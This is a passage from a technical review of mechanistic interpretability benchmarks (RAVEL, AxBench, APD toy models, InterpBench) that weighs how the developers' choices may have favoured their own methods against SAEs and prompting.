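Geiger, Wu, Potts and two others had introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) in 2023. It looks for $k$ directions that together hold an attribute. Let the columns of $Q$ be these directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. With $h$ as the Paris activation and $h'$ as the Tokyo activation, the swap is

$$h\;\leftarrow\;h+QQ^{\top}(h'-h).$$

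This gives the Paris activation Tokyo's values along the $k$ directions and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Training adjusts $Q$ so that the model answers with Tokyo's value. This improves the Cause score, but the training does not penalize changes to the other attributes.

The new method, multi-task DAS, adds that protection. For an attribute $A$ from the set $\mathcal{A}$, it minimises

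$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cause}}+\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|-1}\sum_{A^*\neq A}\mathcal{L}_{\text{Iso}}(A^*).$$

The first term is small when the swap changes $A$ correctly, and each term in the sum is small when another attribute $A^*$ keeps its value. The benchmark's score combines the same two criteria, also with equal weights. Multi-task DAS therefore trains for almost exactly what the test measures, although the test uses entities or prompts that the method has not seen.

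| Method | Learns from | Score on new entities | Score on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task DAS | Swaps with known answers | 60.1% | 65.6% |
| DAS | Swaps with known answers | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task masking | Swaps with known answers | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| Masking | Swaps with known answers | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| Adversarial probe | Attribute labels | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| SAE | Unlabelled text | 48.6% | 46.8% |
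| Copying the whole activation | Nothing | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Principal component analysis | Unlabelled activations | 39.5% | 39.1% |

Masking chooses individual numbers in the activation instead of directions. Huang and colleagues gave it the multi-task training as well, which raised its scores by 1.5 and 4.1 points. With the same training, DAS was still 6.4 and 11.7 points ahead, so the match between training and score cannot explain all of its lead. Huang and colleagues also tested DAS without multi-task training, the new part of their method. Pawel and colleagues had to remove this kind of comparison to make AINET look good.

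Huang and colleagues ran the SAE less well. It had 16,384 features, but they trained it on only 100,000 sentences for each kind of entity. The SAEs in Chanin's audit had been trained on 100 million tokens, or pieces of words, before their first test. Huang and colleagues also warned that an SAE represents the model less faithfully when it reconstructs activations imperfectly. Later researchers often add the part the SAE failed to reconstruct back after the edit. The SAE scored slightly below what an edit with no effect should get, which may reflect this set-up more than the limits of SAEs.

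Multi-task DAS held first place on RAVEL for about a year. *HyperDAS* (2025) introduced a method in which a second neural network chooses where and how to edit. The method beat multi-task DAS even when a single version handled all five kinds of entity. However, it did not come from a rival group. Jiuding Sun, who led the project, soon worked with Wu, Potts and Geiger on a simplified form for steering.

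Later work gives some support to the broader conclusion that methods trained on labelled swaps beat SAEs. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) summarises another benchmark, MIB, in which supervised DAS again outperformed SAE features. Groups with no stake in RAVEL's original ranking now use the benchmark too. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) used the version in SAEBench to test SAEs on models with some of their weights removed. In Chanin's audit, one RAVEL score was among the few that could distinguish similar SAEs. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) applied multi-task DAS to a newer Llama model, and *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) still used RAVEL as a test in November 2026.

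### How AxBench scores detection and steering

AxBench, by Wu, Aryaman Arora and others, tests methods on two tasks, using the models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In concept detection, a method uses a model's activations to determine whether a text contains a concept, such as terms related to apple trees. In steering, the method edits the activations so that the model includes the concept in its answers.

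AxBench's concepts are labels for SAE features. Google DeepMind had released SAEs for these models, called Gemma Scope, and the website Neuronpedia published automatically written labels for their features. AxBench uses 500 of these labels for each of two layers in each model. According to *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the training data has 144 pairs of an instruction and a response for each concept, and half of the responses contain the concept. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the responses that contain it.

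Detection uses the AUC again, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection 1. For steering, the model answers new instructions while the method edits its activations. GPT-4o-mini then rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), relevance to the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\frac{3}{1/c+1/i+1/f}.$$

The overall score is 0 if any of the three ratings is 0. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives an example in which someone asks for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, and a model steered towards China describes Beijing. The answer gets full marks for the concept but 0 for relevance, so its overall score is 0.

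A weak edit has no effect and a strong one can make the model repeat a single word, so AxBench uses five instructions per concept to choose the edit's strength and five others to measure the result.

### ReFT-r1 and its rivals

The group's new method, ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation finetuning), learns one direction $w$ for each concept. Its training has two aims: the activation's strength along $w$ should show whether the concept is present, and adding $w$ should make the model write the responses that contain it. To steer, ReFT-r1 adds a multiple of the direction to the activation:

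$$h\;\leftarrow\;h+\alpha w.$$

DiffMean, a simpler competing method, subtracts the average activation for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. The competing SAE method uses the direction of the feature labeled with the concept. A variant, SAE-A, uses the training examples to choose the feature that best detects the concept.

AxBench also includes prompting, in which GPT-4o-mini writes an instruction telling the model to include the concept. LoRA and LoReFT are fine-tuning methods. LoRA adds small trainable matrices to the model's weights, while LoReFT trains more flexible edits to its activations. The table combines results from Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard*, which also ranks steering methods, with the fine-tuning scores that later papers repeat.

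| Method | Detection, average AUC | Steering, 2B model, layer 20 | Steering, 9B model, layer 20 | Steering, 9B model, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | – | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| DiffMean | 0.942 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
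| SAE-A | 0.917 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 |

ReFT-r1 ranked third on average in detection, behind DiffMean and a linear probe (0.940). In steering, it trailed prompting and both fine-tuning methods.

The detection result is particularly hard to reconcile with a simple charge of bias. ReFT-r1 was the best method in three of the four combinations of model and layer. It lost first place overall only because it scored 0.869 on layer 31 of the larger model. Without that layer, it would have averaged 0.961 and DiffMean 0.950. A team determined to win could have left that layer out and given an ordinary reason, such as the cost of computing, but this team reported all four combinations.

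AxBench's developers still had something to gain from the ranking. Prompting does not explain what happens inside a model, so losing to it does little to discredit an interpretability method. Among the methods that add a single direction, their ReFT-r1 was clearly the best at steering. LoReFT, the best of the fine-tuning methods, also came from this group. The developers released collections of ReFT-r1 and DiffMean directions as large as an SAE's, so they were offering a substitute for SAEs, which had done badly. They also described ReFT-r1 as competitive on both tasks, which is generous for steering, since its score at layer 31 was only 37% of prompting's.

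### Choosing SAE features by their effect

AxBench's most disputed result is the low steering score for SAEs. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, attributed much of it to the choice of features. Neuronpedia's labels mostly describe the texts that activate a feature, and amplifying a feature chosen by its label may do little. For example, one feature in an early layer of Gemma-2-2B is active on the word "primary". Amplifying it strongly made the model write "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Amplifying a feature in a later layer that promotes the word "hair" produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

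SAE-A's results fit this explanation. Choosing features by how well they detect a concept raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering.

Arad and colleagues therefore proposed an output score. They first compare a feature's direction with the model's vocabulary, which gives a list of the 20 tokens that the feature should promote. They then amplify the feature while the model continues a neutral phrase, "In my experience,", and look at the token from the list that now ranks highest. With $p$ as its probability, $r$ as its rank and $|V|$ as the size of the vocabulary, the output score is the increase in

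$$\left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p.$$

Features with high output scores are mostly in later layers. Arad and colleagues tested them on AxBench by removing the features whose output score fell below a threshold and averaging the steering scores of the rest.

| SAE features in Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| AxBench's published result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| New run, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
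| Output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

With the strictest filter, SAEs scored higher than ReFT-r1 at layer 31, where ReFT-r1 scored 0.401, and reached 87% of ReFT-r1's score of 0.630 at layer 20. Arad and colleagues give 90.7% for layer 20, but that figure matches a comparison with LoRA. They concluded that SAEs are comparable to supervised methods if researchers choose the features well.

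### Why the SAE score rose

Much of the improvement appeared without any filtering. At layer 31, the run with no filter already showed 0.247 of the total 0.330 rise in score, or three quarters. Arad and colleagues noticed this higher starting point and suggested that it might come from different instructions, because AxBench's developers had not released theirs, or from the unreliability of a language model as judge. They had also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

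The order in which Arad and colleagues averaged the ratings could also have raised the scores. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer's three ratings and then averages over answers. Arad and colleagues first averaged each rating over a concept's five test answers and then took the harmonic mean. Suppose one fluent answer expresses the concept but ignores the instruction, and another follows the instruction but leaves out the concept. Their ratings for concept, relevance and fluency are (2, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 2). Under AxBench's rule, both answers score 0, so the average is 0. Averaging first gives (1, 1, 2), which has a harmonic mean of 1.2. For the same ratings, averaging first can never give a lower score.

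This matters because Arad and colleagues copied the scores of ReFT-r1 and the other rivals from AxBench instead of rerunning them, so only the SAEs benefited from the new averaging and, if it was more lenient, the new judge. Jørgensen and Hansen, who used AxBench's order of averaging, also steered with 100 random features under their Neuronpedia labels. Their results were largely consistent with AxBench's, so the original SAE run was probably not as poor as the re-test makes it look.

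The filter causes a second problem. When it removes a feature, it also drops that feature's concept, such as apple trees, from the average instead of finding a better feature for it. The copied scores for ReFT-r1 still cover all the concepts, including any that are hard for every method. In a separate experiment on randomly chosen features, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of them.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) shows how dropping concepts can raise an average. It applied a minimum standard of fluency and relevance to 50 AxBench concepts and kept only those on which every method met it. When a stricter standard cut the number kept from 45 to 32, one method's apparent gain over the unsteered model rose from 96% to 119%. The gain rose only because the method had done badly on the concepts that were dropped.

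*From Input to Output* (2026) re-tested the output score on 500 concepts at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, counting how many concepts remained after filtering. Its own filter uses a language model to analyze both what activates a feature and how the feature changes the output. Across the full range from keeping few concepts to keeping all of them, this filter did 23.2% better than no filter and 30.5% better than the output score. These figures imply that the output score did about 6% worse than no filter. The comparison shows that the benefit is not general, but it doesn't refute the results for the larger model, because it covers only one layer of the smaller model and comes from the developers of a competing filter.

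The wider point about selection has held up better. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found, across several tasks and steering methods, that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour are often not the best for producing it.

### Better labels and better training

Jørgensen and Hansen changed the labels instead. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for SAE features active on posts with a given tag. After some filtering, they kept the 50 best matches. For several forums, steering with these features came close to AxBench's LoRA score on Gemma-2-9B. Leaving out Arad and colleagues' output score made only a modest difference.

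Jørgensen and Hansen developed the procedure on one layer and seven forums. It also worked on another layer and four more forums, but it did not work well on a Llama model. Their concepts differ from AxBench's and are probably easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. Because they kept only tags with a well-matching feature, their result applies to concepts that an SAE represents well. For those concepts, poor labels seem to have been a large part of the problem.

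They also found that the judge made mistakes. When a model steered towards Spain answered a programming question with a comment in Spanish, the judge gave it 0 for the concept. Such mistakes could lower every method's score. A small trial with Danish students found no clear evidence that the judge favoured one method over another.

AxBench understated the performance of the simplest supervised method, a single steering vector, as well as that of SAEs. The nearest equivalent in the benchmark scored just 0.024 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. Wu and colleagues, some of whom had built AxBench, later returned to the method. This time they varied the strength of the edit during training and tried 72 combinations of settings. The vector scored 0.788, well above ReFT-r1's 0.630, although both methods add one direction to the activation. ReFT-r1's lead over other methods of this kind therefore depended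 partly on how well the developers had trained the alternatives.

The 2025 paper compared methods more evenly, giving each training objective the same number of tuning runs. In it, Wu and colleagues introduced a new objective, RePS, which trains the model to prefer the response with the concept when the edit is on and the ordinary response when the edit is reversed. RePS raised the steering vector's score further, to 0.892. The gain would have looked far larger to most readers if the comparison had still been with 0.024.

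### A task made for labelled examples

Even perfectly run SAEs would have been at a disadvantage on AxBench. ReFT-r1 is trained on 144 examples of each concept, while the standard SAE gets only a label. GPT-4o-mini also judged the results after writing the responses that ReFT-r1 is trained to imitate, so the scores might favour methods that copy its way of working a concept into an answer.

AxBench takes its concepts from SAE labels, which guarantees that each concept has a feature with a matching name. This seems to favour SAEs, but it can also lower their scores when a label is inaccurate, because AxBench tests the label and the feature together. Suppose a feature responds to fruit in general and Neuronpedia labels it "apple trees". GPT-4o-mini writes examples about apple trees, and ReFT-r1 learns that concept from them. The SAE steers the model towards fruit in general, so it loses points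 on the concept score.

This is a fair test for someone who wants a model to talk about a particular topic and can generate examples, but it doesn't test the main use of SAEs well, which is finding features nobody had thought to look for. RAVEL has the same limitation, because the researcher has to name the attribute in advance. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that prompting also has a built-in advantage on AxBench, because developers train chat models to follow instructions.

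### Prompting after 2025

*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) re-ran prompting on Gemma-2-9B and got 1.079, almost the same as the original 1.075. But prompting's lead over other methods has shrunk. On the smaller Gemma-2-2B, a RePS steering vector beat prompting 0.756 to 0.698 at layer 10, though not at layer 20. On the newer and much larger Gemma-3-27B, prompting was still ahead, 1.547 to 1.269.

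*HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) comes from a team that includes three of AxBench's developers. The team trained a second network to produce a steering vector from a written description of the concept. HyperSteer narrowly beat prompting on the 9B model for concepts from its training data, by 1.091 to 1.075, but lost on new concepts, by 0.934 to 1.091. The comparison on new concepts is fairer because prompting needs no training on any concept.

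Stanford NLP's leaderboard uses the first. It ranks HyperSteer top with an average of 0.917, ahead of prompting with 0.894, but HyperSteer's average covers only two of the four settings, while prompting's covers all four. On those two settings, prompting averages 0.903. The leaderboard also lists the filtered SAEs of Arad and colleagues, just below ReFT-r1. The SAEs' scores use the more favourable way of averaging and cover only the concepts that passed the filter.

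Methods from outside the group have since done better. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trained edits to imitate a prompt's effect on the activations, and beat prompting at layer 20 of both Gemma-2 models. The gain came from including the concept more fully, but on the smaller model the answers became noticeably less relevant to the instruction. The claim that prompting beats every method that edits activations is therefore out of date for these models.

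Zhengxuan Wu, one of AxBench's developers, wrote in *On representation steering* (2025) that representation steering methods, including those AxBench's developers had proposed, still lagged behind prompting. Wu added that the usual defence of these methods, that they need much less computation to run, is mostly unfounded because a steering prompt adds very little computation to a long conversation.

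The conclusion about SAEs has held up in a narrower form. With well-chosen features and accurate labels, SAEs can steer far better than AxBench reported, and probably better than DiffMean. But even Jørgensen and Hansen, who called their paper a partial rebuttal, found that SAEs did not match prompting. No re-test has yet shown SAEs beating ReFT-r1 on the same concepts under the same judge.

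## Parameter decomposition and its toy models

RAVEL and AxBench test methods on language models whose mechanisms nobody fully knows. The developers of attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) instead trained small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. One of these networks probably works differently from what they expected, which changes what we can conclude from APD's success on it.

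### Splitting the weights

APD splits a network's weights into parts, whereas SAEs split its activations. The weights are the numbers that the network learned in training and applies to every input. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced APD in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They assumed that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on any one input. For example, if one part of the weights stores the fact that the sky is blue, deleting that part should not affect an answer about chess.

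APD looks for components, each a set of weights as large as the network's own. The components should add up to the original weights, only a few of them should be needed for any input, and each should be simple. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\Big\lVert\theta-\sum_c P_c\Big\rVert^2+\beta\,D\Big(f(x;\theta),\,f\big(x;\textstyle\sum_{c\in\text{top }k}P_c\big)\Big)+\alpha\sum_{c\in\text{top }k}\sum_{l,m}\lvert\lambda_{c,l,m}\rvert^{p}.$$

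Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $P_c$ is component $c$, and $f$ is the output for input $x$. The first term is small when the components add up to the original weights. To compute the second term, APD estimates how much each component affects the output, runs the network with only the top $k$ components, and measures the change in output with $D$. The third term penalises complicated components. The singular values $\lambda_{c,l,m}$ measure how strongly a component acts along each of its independent directions in layer $l$. When $p$ is below 1, the penalty pushes most of these values to zero.

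### The case for new toy models

Existing tests did not suit this kind of method. SynthSAEBench, which appeared a year later, would not have helped either, because it supplies artificial activations without a network whose weights could be split. Language models were too large to use as tests, since each APD component takes up as much memory as the whole network.

In episode 41 of the podcast AXRP (2025), Lee Sharkey, one of APD's developers, said that they wanted the method to work first in simple cases where they could easily see the right answer. They had found it hard to train networks that compute in several steps but whose mechanisms they could still be fairly sure of. They also wrote one network's weights by hand, but APD was so hard to train on it that they published what they called a cherry-picked example from many runs.

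Networks that other researchers had already explained were not always suitable either. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested networks trained on multiplication in mathematical groups. Sharkey replied that these might use all their mechanisms on every input, in which case APD would just return the original network.

The developers therefore had good reasons to build their own tests, but they then had to show both that a network contained certain mechanisms and that APD could find them.

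### What the networks were supposed to contain

Braun and colleagues took their first network from a 2022 study of superposition by Nelson Elhage and others. It compresses five features into two numbers, or 40 features into ten, and then reconstructs them:

$$\hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x+b).$$

ReLU keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. When only one feature is present, the network needs only that feature's column of $W$, so the developers expected one component per column. APD found the directions of the columns almost perfectly, but the columns it produced were about 7% to 11% too short.

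Sharkey called the columns the ground truth because they add up to the original weights, few are needed at once, and each is simple. APD aims for these same three properties, so a method with different aims could reasonably give a different answer.

The developers also used the expected answer to choose APD's settings. According to Sharkey, they could search for values of $k$ that gave the known mechanisms. Users of a real model could not do this. Tests of clustering programs have the same problem. Braun and colleagues acknowledged that APD often needed extensive tuning.

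They designed the other two main networks themselves. One, the compressed-computation network, appeared to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. The other spread the same task over two layers of 25 neurons each. APD found components that spanned both layers, though more of them combined two functions than in the single-layer network.

### A hundred functions and fifty neurons

The compressed-computation network receives 100 numbers, most of them zero and the rest between −1 and 1. For each input $x_i$, it should return $x_i+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$. A direct connection carries a copy of the input to the output, so the neurons only need to compute the 100 ReLU values.

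A simple strategy would assign one neuron to each of 50 inputs and ignore the other 50. When an ignored input is present, its average squared error is 1/6, so the average over all 100 inputs is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network's average was about 0.06, and it treated all inputs much the same, so it seemed to share its neurons among all 100 functions.

Braun and colleagues expected each function to have one component that used several neurons, and APD found such components. They also deleted half of the components at random. The output usually changed little if they kept the components for the inputs present, but the error rose sharply if they deleted those too.

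Braun and colleagues were more cautious about how the network worked. In computation in superposition, a network computes more functions than it has neurons, which is possible because it uses only a few of them at a time. They suspected that their network depended less on this sparsity than computation in superposition should. They could not settle the question, so they used a separate name, "compressed computation".

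### An unintended second task

Bhagat, Molas Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the network's advantage to the direct connection. The network stores each input along a fixed random direction $e_i$ in a space of 1,000 dimensions and reads the output along the same direction. These directions are not exactly perpendicular, so a little of every input leaks into the other outputs. The neurons can reduce the error by correcting this leakage as well as computing the ReLU values. Their actual target for output $i$ is

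$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\sum_{j}M_{ij}x_j,\qquad M_{ij}=-\,e_i\cdot e_j\ \text{ for } i\neq j,\quad M_{ii}=0.$$

In 1,000 dimensions, the overlaps $e_i\cdot e_j$ are typically about $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.03. The matrix $M$ makes the task easier, although it looks like an added difficulty.

A simplified case with two inputs and one neuron, ignoring the ReLU, shows how this can happen. Without mixing, the target is $(x_1, x_2)$. The neuron can pass on only one combination of the inputs. If it passes on their sum, it loses their difference. If $M_{12}=M_{21}=0.3$, the target becomes $(x_1+0.3x_2,\;x_2+0.3x_1)$, which multiplies the sum by 1.3 and the difference by 0.7. The neuron still passes on only the sum, so it computes no more functions than before, but the squared error from the missing difference falls from 1 to 0.49.

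To test their explanation, Bhagat and colleagues replaced the original network with a simpler one in which they could set $M$ directly. When they set $M$ to zero, the network no longer beat the simple strategy. As they increased the mixing from zero, the error at first fell almost linearly, then rose once the mixing became large. A random symmetric $M$ gave nearly the same results as the original overlaps.

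Braun and colleagues had thought the direct connection might merely help training find a good solution. Bhagat and colleagues tested this by training a network with mixing and then continuing its training without mixing. The error immediately rose to at least the level of the simple strategy. They also found that the neurons mostly used the 50 or so directions that $M$ strengthens. Weights they constructed from $M$ without training also beat the simple strategy, though by less than the trained network did.

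They concluded that the network was probably not computing in superposition and was unlikely to be a suitable toy model of it. They had not fully worked out how it computed its output.

The original choice of 1,000 dimensions may have helped hide the problem. Braun and colleagues wrote that they chose this size because it let the trained network beat the simple strategy. Bhagat and colleagues found that this size gave close to the best amount of mixing, and called this a coincidence. But developers who look for a size at which the network beats the simple strategy will tend to choose one with a helpful amount of mixing.

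### How independent the re-analysis was

Stefan Heimersheim, who worked on both papers, helped develop and train the compressed-computation network and later supervised the re-analysis, ran its final experiments and helped write it. Through two mentoring programmes, Jai Bhagat and Sara Molas Medina did most of the work on the re-analysis, with early contributions from Giorgi Giglemiani. None of the three was an author on the APD paper.

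The re-analysis was therefore only partly independent. Heimersheim's involvement probably makes the negative result more credible, because the result counted against Heimersheim's earlier work and because an insider was unlikely to have misunderstood the network. The team also released its code, and the central test, setting $M$ to zero, is simple enough for outsiders to repeat.

### What remains of APD's result

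The re-analysis does not show that APD gave a wrong answer. If $W_{\text{in}}$ holds the weights leading into the neurons, the neurons receive

$$W_{\text{in}}\sum_i x_i e_i=\sum_i x_i\,(W_{\text{in}}e_i).$$

Each input has its own term in this sum, which is zero when that input is zero. When few inputs are nonzero at a time, splitting these weights into 100 parts therefore meets APD's aims, whether the neurons compute ReLU values, correct leakage or do both. The deletion experiment also remains valid, because it compared the components with the network's actual behaviour.

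However, the result is less impressive than it seemed. The network was meant to show that APD can separate functions that share neurons. If the network does not compute 100 functions in superposition, APD has passed a test closer to the first one, where each feature had its own column. The same doubt probably applies to the two-layer network because it has the same kind of direct connection, although Bhagat and colleagues analysed only the single-layer version.

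Optimistic bias doesn't explain this error well. Braun and colleagues chose the network's size based on how well the network performed, not how well APD did on it. They could have made the same mistake building it for someone else's method.

### Stochastic parameter decomposition

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced APD in the same month as the re-analysis. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into simple pieces that each read from one direction and write to another. A small network estimates the importance $g_c$ of each piece for the current input, on a scale from 0 to 1. SPD then multiplies the piece by

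$$m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c,$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 0.95 keeps at least 95% of its strength, while a piece with importance 0 can lose all of it. Training penalises high importance but also requires the output to stay the same under these random reductions. SPD therefore has no $k$ to choose.

Bushnaq and colleagues reused all three of APD's main toy models and added harder ones. One of these inserts an identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, into the middle of Elhage's network. The right answer is fairly clear in this case. In two dimensions, SPD should split the identity into exactly two pieces and use both on almost every input. The table shows how well both methods recovered the columns of $W$. A score of 1 is perfect on both measures.

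| Network | APD, direction | APD, length | SPD, direction | SPD, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with identity matrix | Failed | – | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with identity matrix | Failed | – | 1.000 | 1.031 |

The added networks favour the new method, because the older one, APD, fails on them. But the same team developed APD, so inexperience with it probably didn't cause the failures.

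The results on the compressed-computation network are harder to interpret. APD had split the weights leading out of the neurons into about 100 parts, one per function. SPD treated them as a single block that the network uses as a whole. Bushnaq and colleagues wrote that they had at first been unsure which answer was right, but now preferred SPD's and attributed APD's to a badly chosen $k$. They also said that SPD's results seemed to fit unpublished theory better.

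They may be right, but they relied largely on SPD to decide on the right answer, so SPD's agreement with that answer is weak evidence that the method works. The paper still counted the network among those with known mechanisms, and mentioned the re-analysis only in a footnote about how the network might perform its task.

### Test models since SPD

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied SPD to a two-layer network resembling a small language model. The network's task requires moving information in two steps, which should force it to form an induction head, a mechanism for continuing repeated patterns. This test is more realistic, but the compressed-computation network was also supposed to have only one good way of solving its task, so researchers need to check which mechanism the trained network learned. The paper also decomposed GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model,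 using only two sentences about athletes and their sports. It warned that when a decomposition covers only a small part of a model, training can write new computations into the unused components.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) moved to a language model with 67 million parameters. As well as reducing supposedly unimportant pieces at random, their new method, VPD, searches for the combination of reductions that does the most damage. They noted that no earlier application of SPD had measured whether its results passed this stricter check.

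Nobody knows the correct decomposition of this model, so VPD's developers ran their own comparison with transcoders, which are small networks trained to imitate another network's layers using few features at a time. VPD reconstructed the model's behaviour better for a given number of active parts, and its parts were about as easy to interpret. One of the developers, Bart Bussmann, had also helped develop the Matryoshka SAE, so the team had experience with methods that split activations.

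A good reconstruction can still miss part of a mechanism. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) pointed out that if two mechanisms do the same job, a method that rewards using few components may keep one and discard the other. None of the original toy models was designed to reveal this fault. The paper included one with duplicate mechanisms, and also found preliminary evidence of the fault in a decomposition of a model's behaviour on CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages.

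Outside researchers have also developed competing parameter decomposition methods. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) of the University of Florida introduced a decomposition that ties each piece of the weights to features in the activations. They demonstrated it on Qwen-3-8B, a far larger language model, and used it to recover mechanisms in a circuit that earlier researchers had described. Because they were demonstrating their own method, this was not a neutral test of APD, SPD or VPD. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that nobody has tested whether parameter decomposition can separate a network's logic from known interference between overlapping directions.

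### A repaired network

A better test of APD and SPD may now be available. In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the direct connection from the compressed-computation network and trained it on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. Bushnaq had suggested changing the error measure.

The change from squared error to the fourth power matters because squared error hardly distinguishes one large mistake from several moderate ones. If one output is right and another is off by 1, the squared errors total 1, and if both are off by 0.7, they total 0.98. With fourth powers, the totals are 1 and 0.48, so handling all inputs moderately well lowers the loss much more. The network still learned only half of the 100 functions when trained with squared error, but it learned all of them about equally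 well with the fourth power.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then worked out how the new network does this. Each input activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron is shared by about 10 to 14 inputs. When they moved one input's activity onto another input's neurons, the network produced the second input's output. A description with only three adjustable numbers and a list of each input's neurons had an error within 13% of the trained network's.

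They said they would use the network to test parameter decomposition. Heimersheim also helped develop APD, so the test would not be independent, but the team would have worked out the network's mechanism before running the methods on it.

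## Separating builders from testers in interpretability

InterpBench, MIB and Anthropic's auditing game went further than Heimersheim's planned test of parameter decomposition in separating the people who build a test from the people whose methods it evaluates.

### InterpBench: training a network to contain a known circuit

A circuit is the set of parts and connections in a network that carries out a particular task. Several methods search for circuits automatically, but nobody knows the correct circuits in a language model. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built 86 small networks with known circuits, all of them transformers, the type of network behind language models.

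An existing tool, Tracr, translates a short program directly into the weights of a transformer. The program might calculate what share of the preceding symbols are an "x". The transformer's circuit is then known with certainty, but most of its weights are zero, which makes it very unlike a network that has learned from data. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained a new transformer to imitate each Tracr network part by part.

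They first matched each part of the Tracr network that contributes to its output with a part in the same layer of the new network. During training, they ran both networks on one input and replaced the activation of a matched part in each with that part's activation on a second input, much as RAVEL swaps activations between Paris and Tokyo. They penalised any difference between the two networks' outputs after the swap.

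This penalty alone would allow parts outside the intended circuit to do some of the calculation. Gupta and colleagues therefore added another, which applies when a swap in one of these outside parts changes the output. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{output}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{inside}}+w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{outside}}.$$

The first term is small when the network gives the right answers without any swap. The second is small when swaps inside the circuit have the same effect in both networks, and the third is small when swaps outside the circuit have no effect. The weight $w$ ranged from 0.4 to 10, depending on the task. For the 16 main networks, training continued until every swap in the validation data gave the required output.

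When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with their averages, only parts of the model inside the circuit affected the output. When they used zeros instead, parts outside the circuit did too. They thought this might mean that the circuits are not entirely correct, but many researchers consider replacement with zeros unreliable.

### ACDC and its rivals

Gupta and colleagues ran five circuit-finding methods on the 16 main networks. ACDC, introduced in 2023, replaces the signal that passes along a connection and drops the connection if the output hardly changes. Subnetwork probing learns which parts of the network it can switch off, and a second version does the same for connections. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every connection at once from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. EAP-IG refines EAP by combining gradients from several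 points between two inputs.

ACDC was significantly better than EAP and both versions of subnetwork probing at telling true connections from false ones, as measured by AUC. It did not differ significantly from EAP-IG on this measure. A randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than a randomly chosen score for the first version of subnetwork probing about 74% of the time.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who later built SynthSAEBench with Chanin, proposed the InterpBench project and also co-authored ACDC. Rohan Gupta and Iván Arcuschin, who had no part in developing ACDC, set up the circuit-finding methods. InterpBench's networks could have favoured ACDC in two ways. They were trained by swapping signals, and ACDC also searches by replacing signals. Their gradients were also very small, possibly because training had continued until every swap worked. Gupta and colleagues pointed this out themselves and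 thought it could explain why subnetwork probing and EAP did worse. But EAP-IG also relies on gradients and still matched ACDC, so small gradients do not hurt every gradient-based method.

A year earlier, Aaquib Syed, Can Rager and Arthur Conmy had introduced EAP in *Attribution patching outperforms automated circuit discovery*, where it beat ACDC. EAP then lost to ACDC on the later benchmark, which was proposed by one of ACDC's authors. Bias toward EAP is not an obvious explanation for EAP's win, though, because Conmy was also the first author of the ACDC paper.

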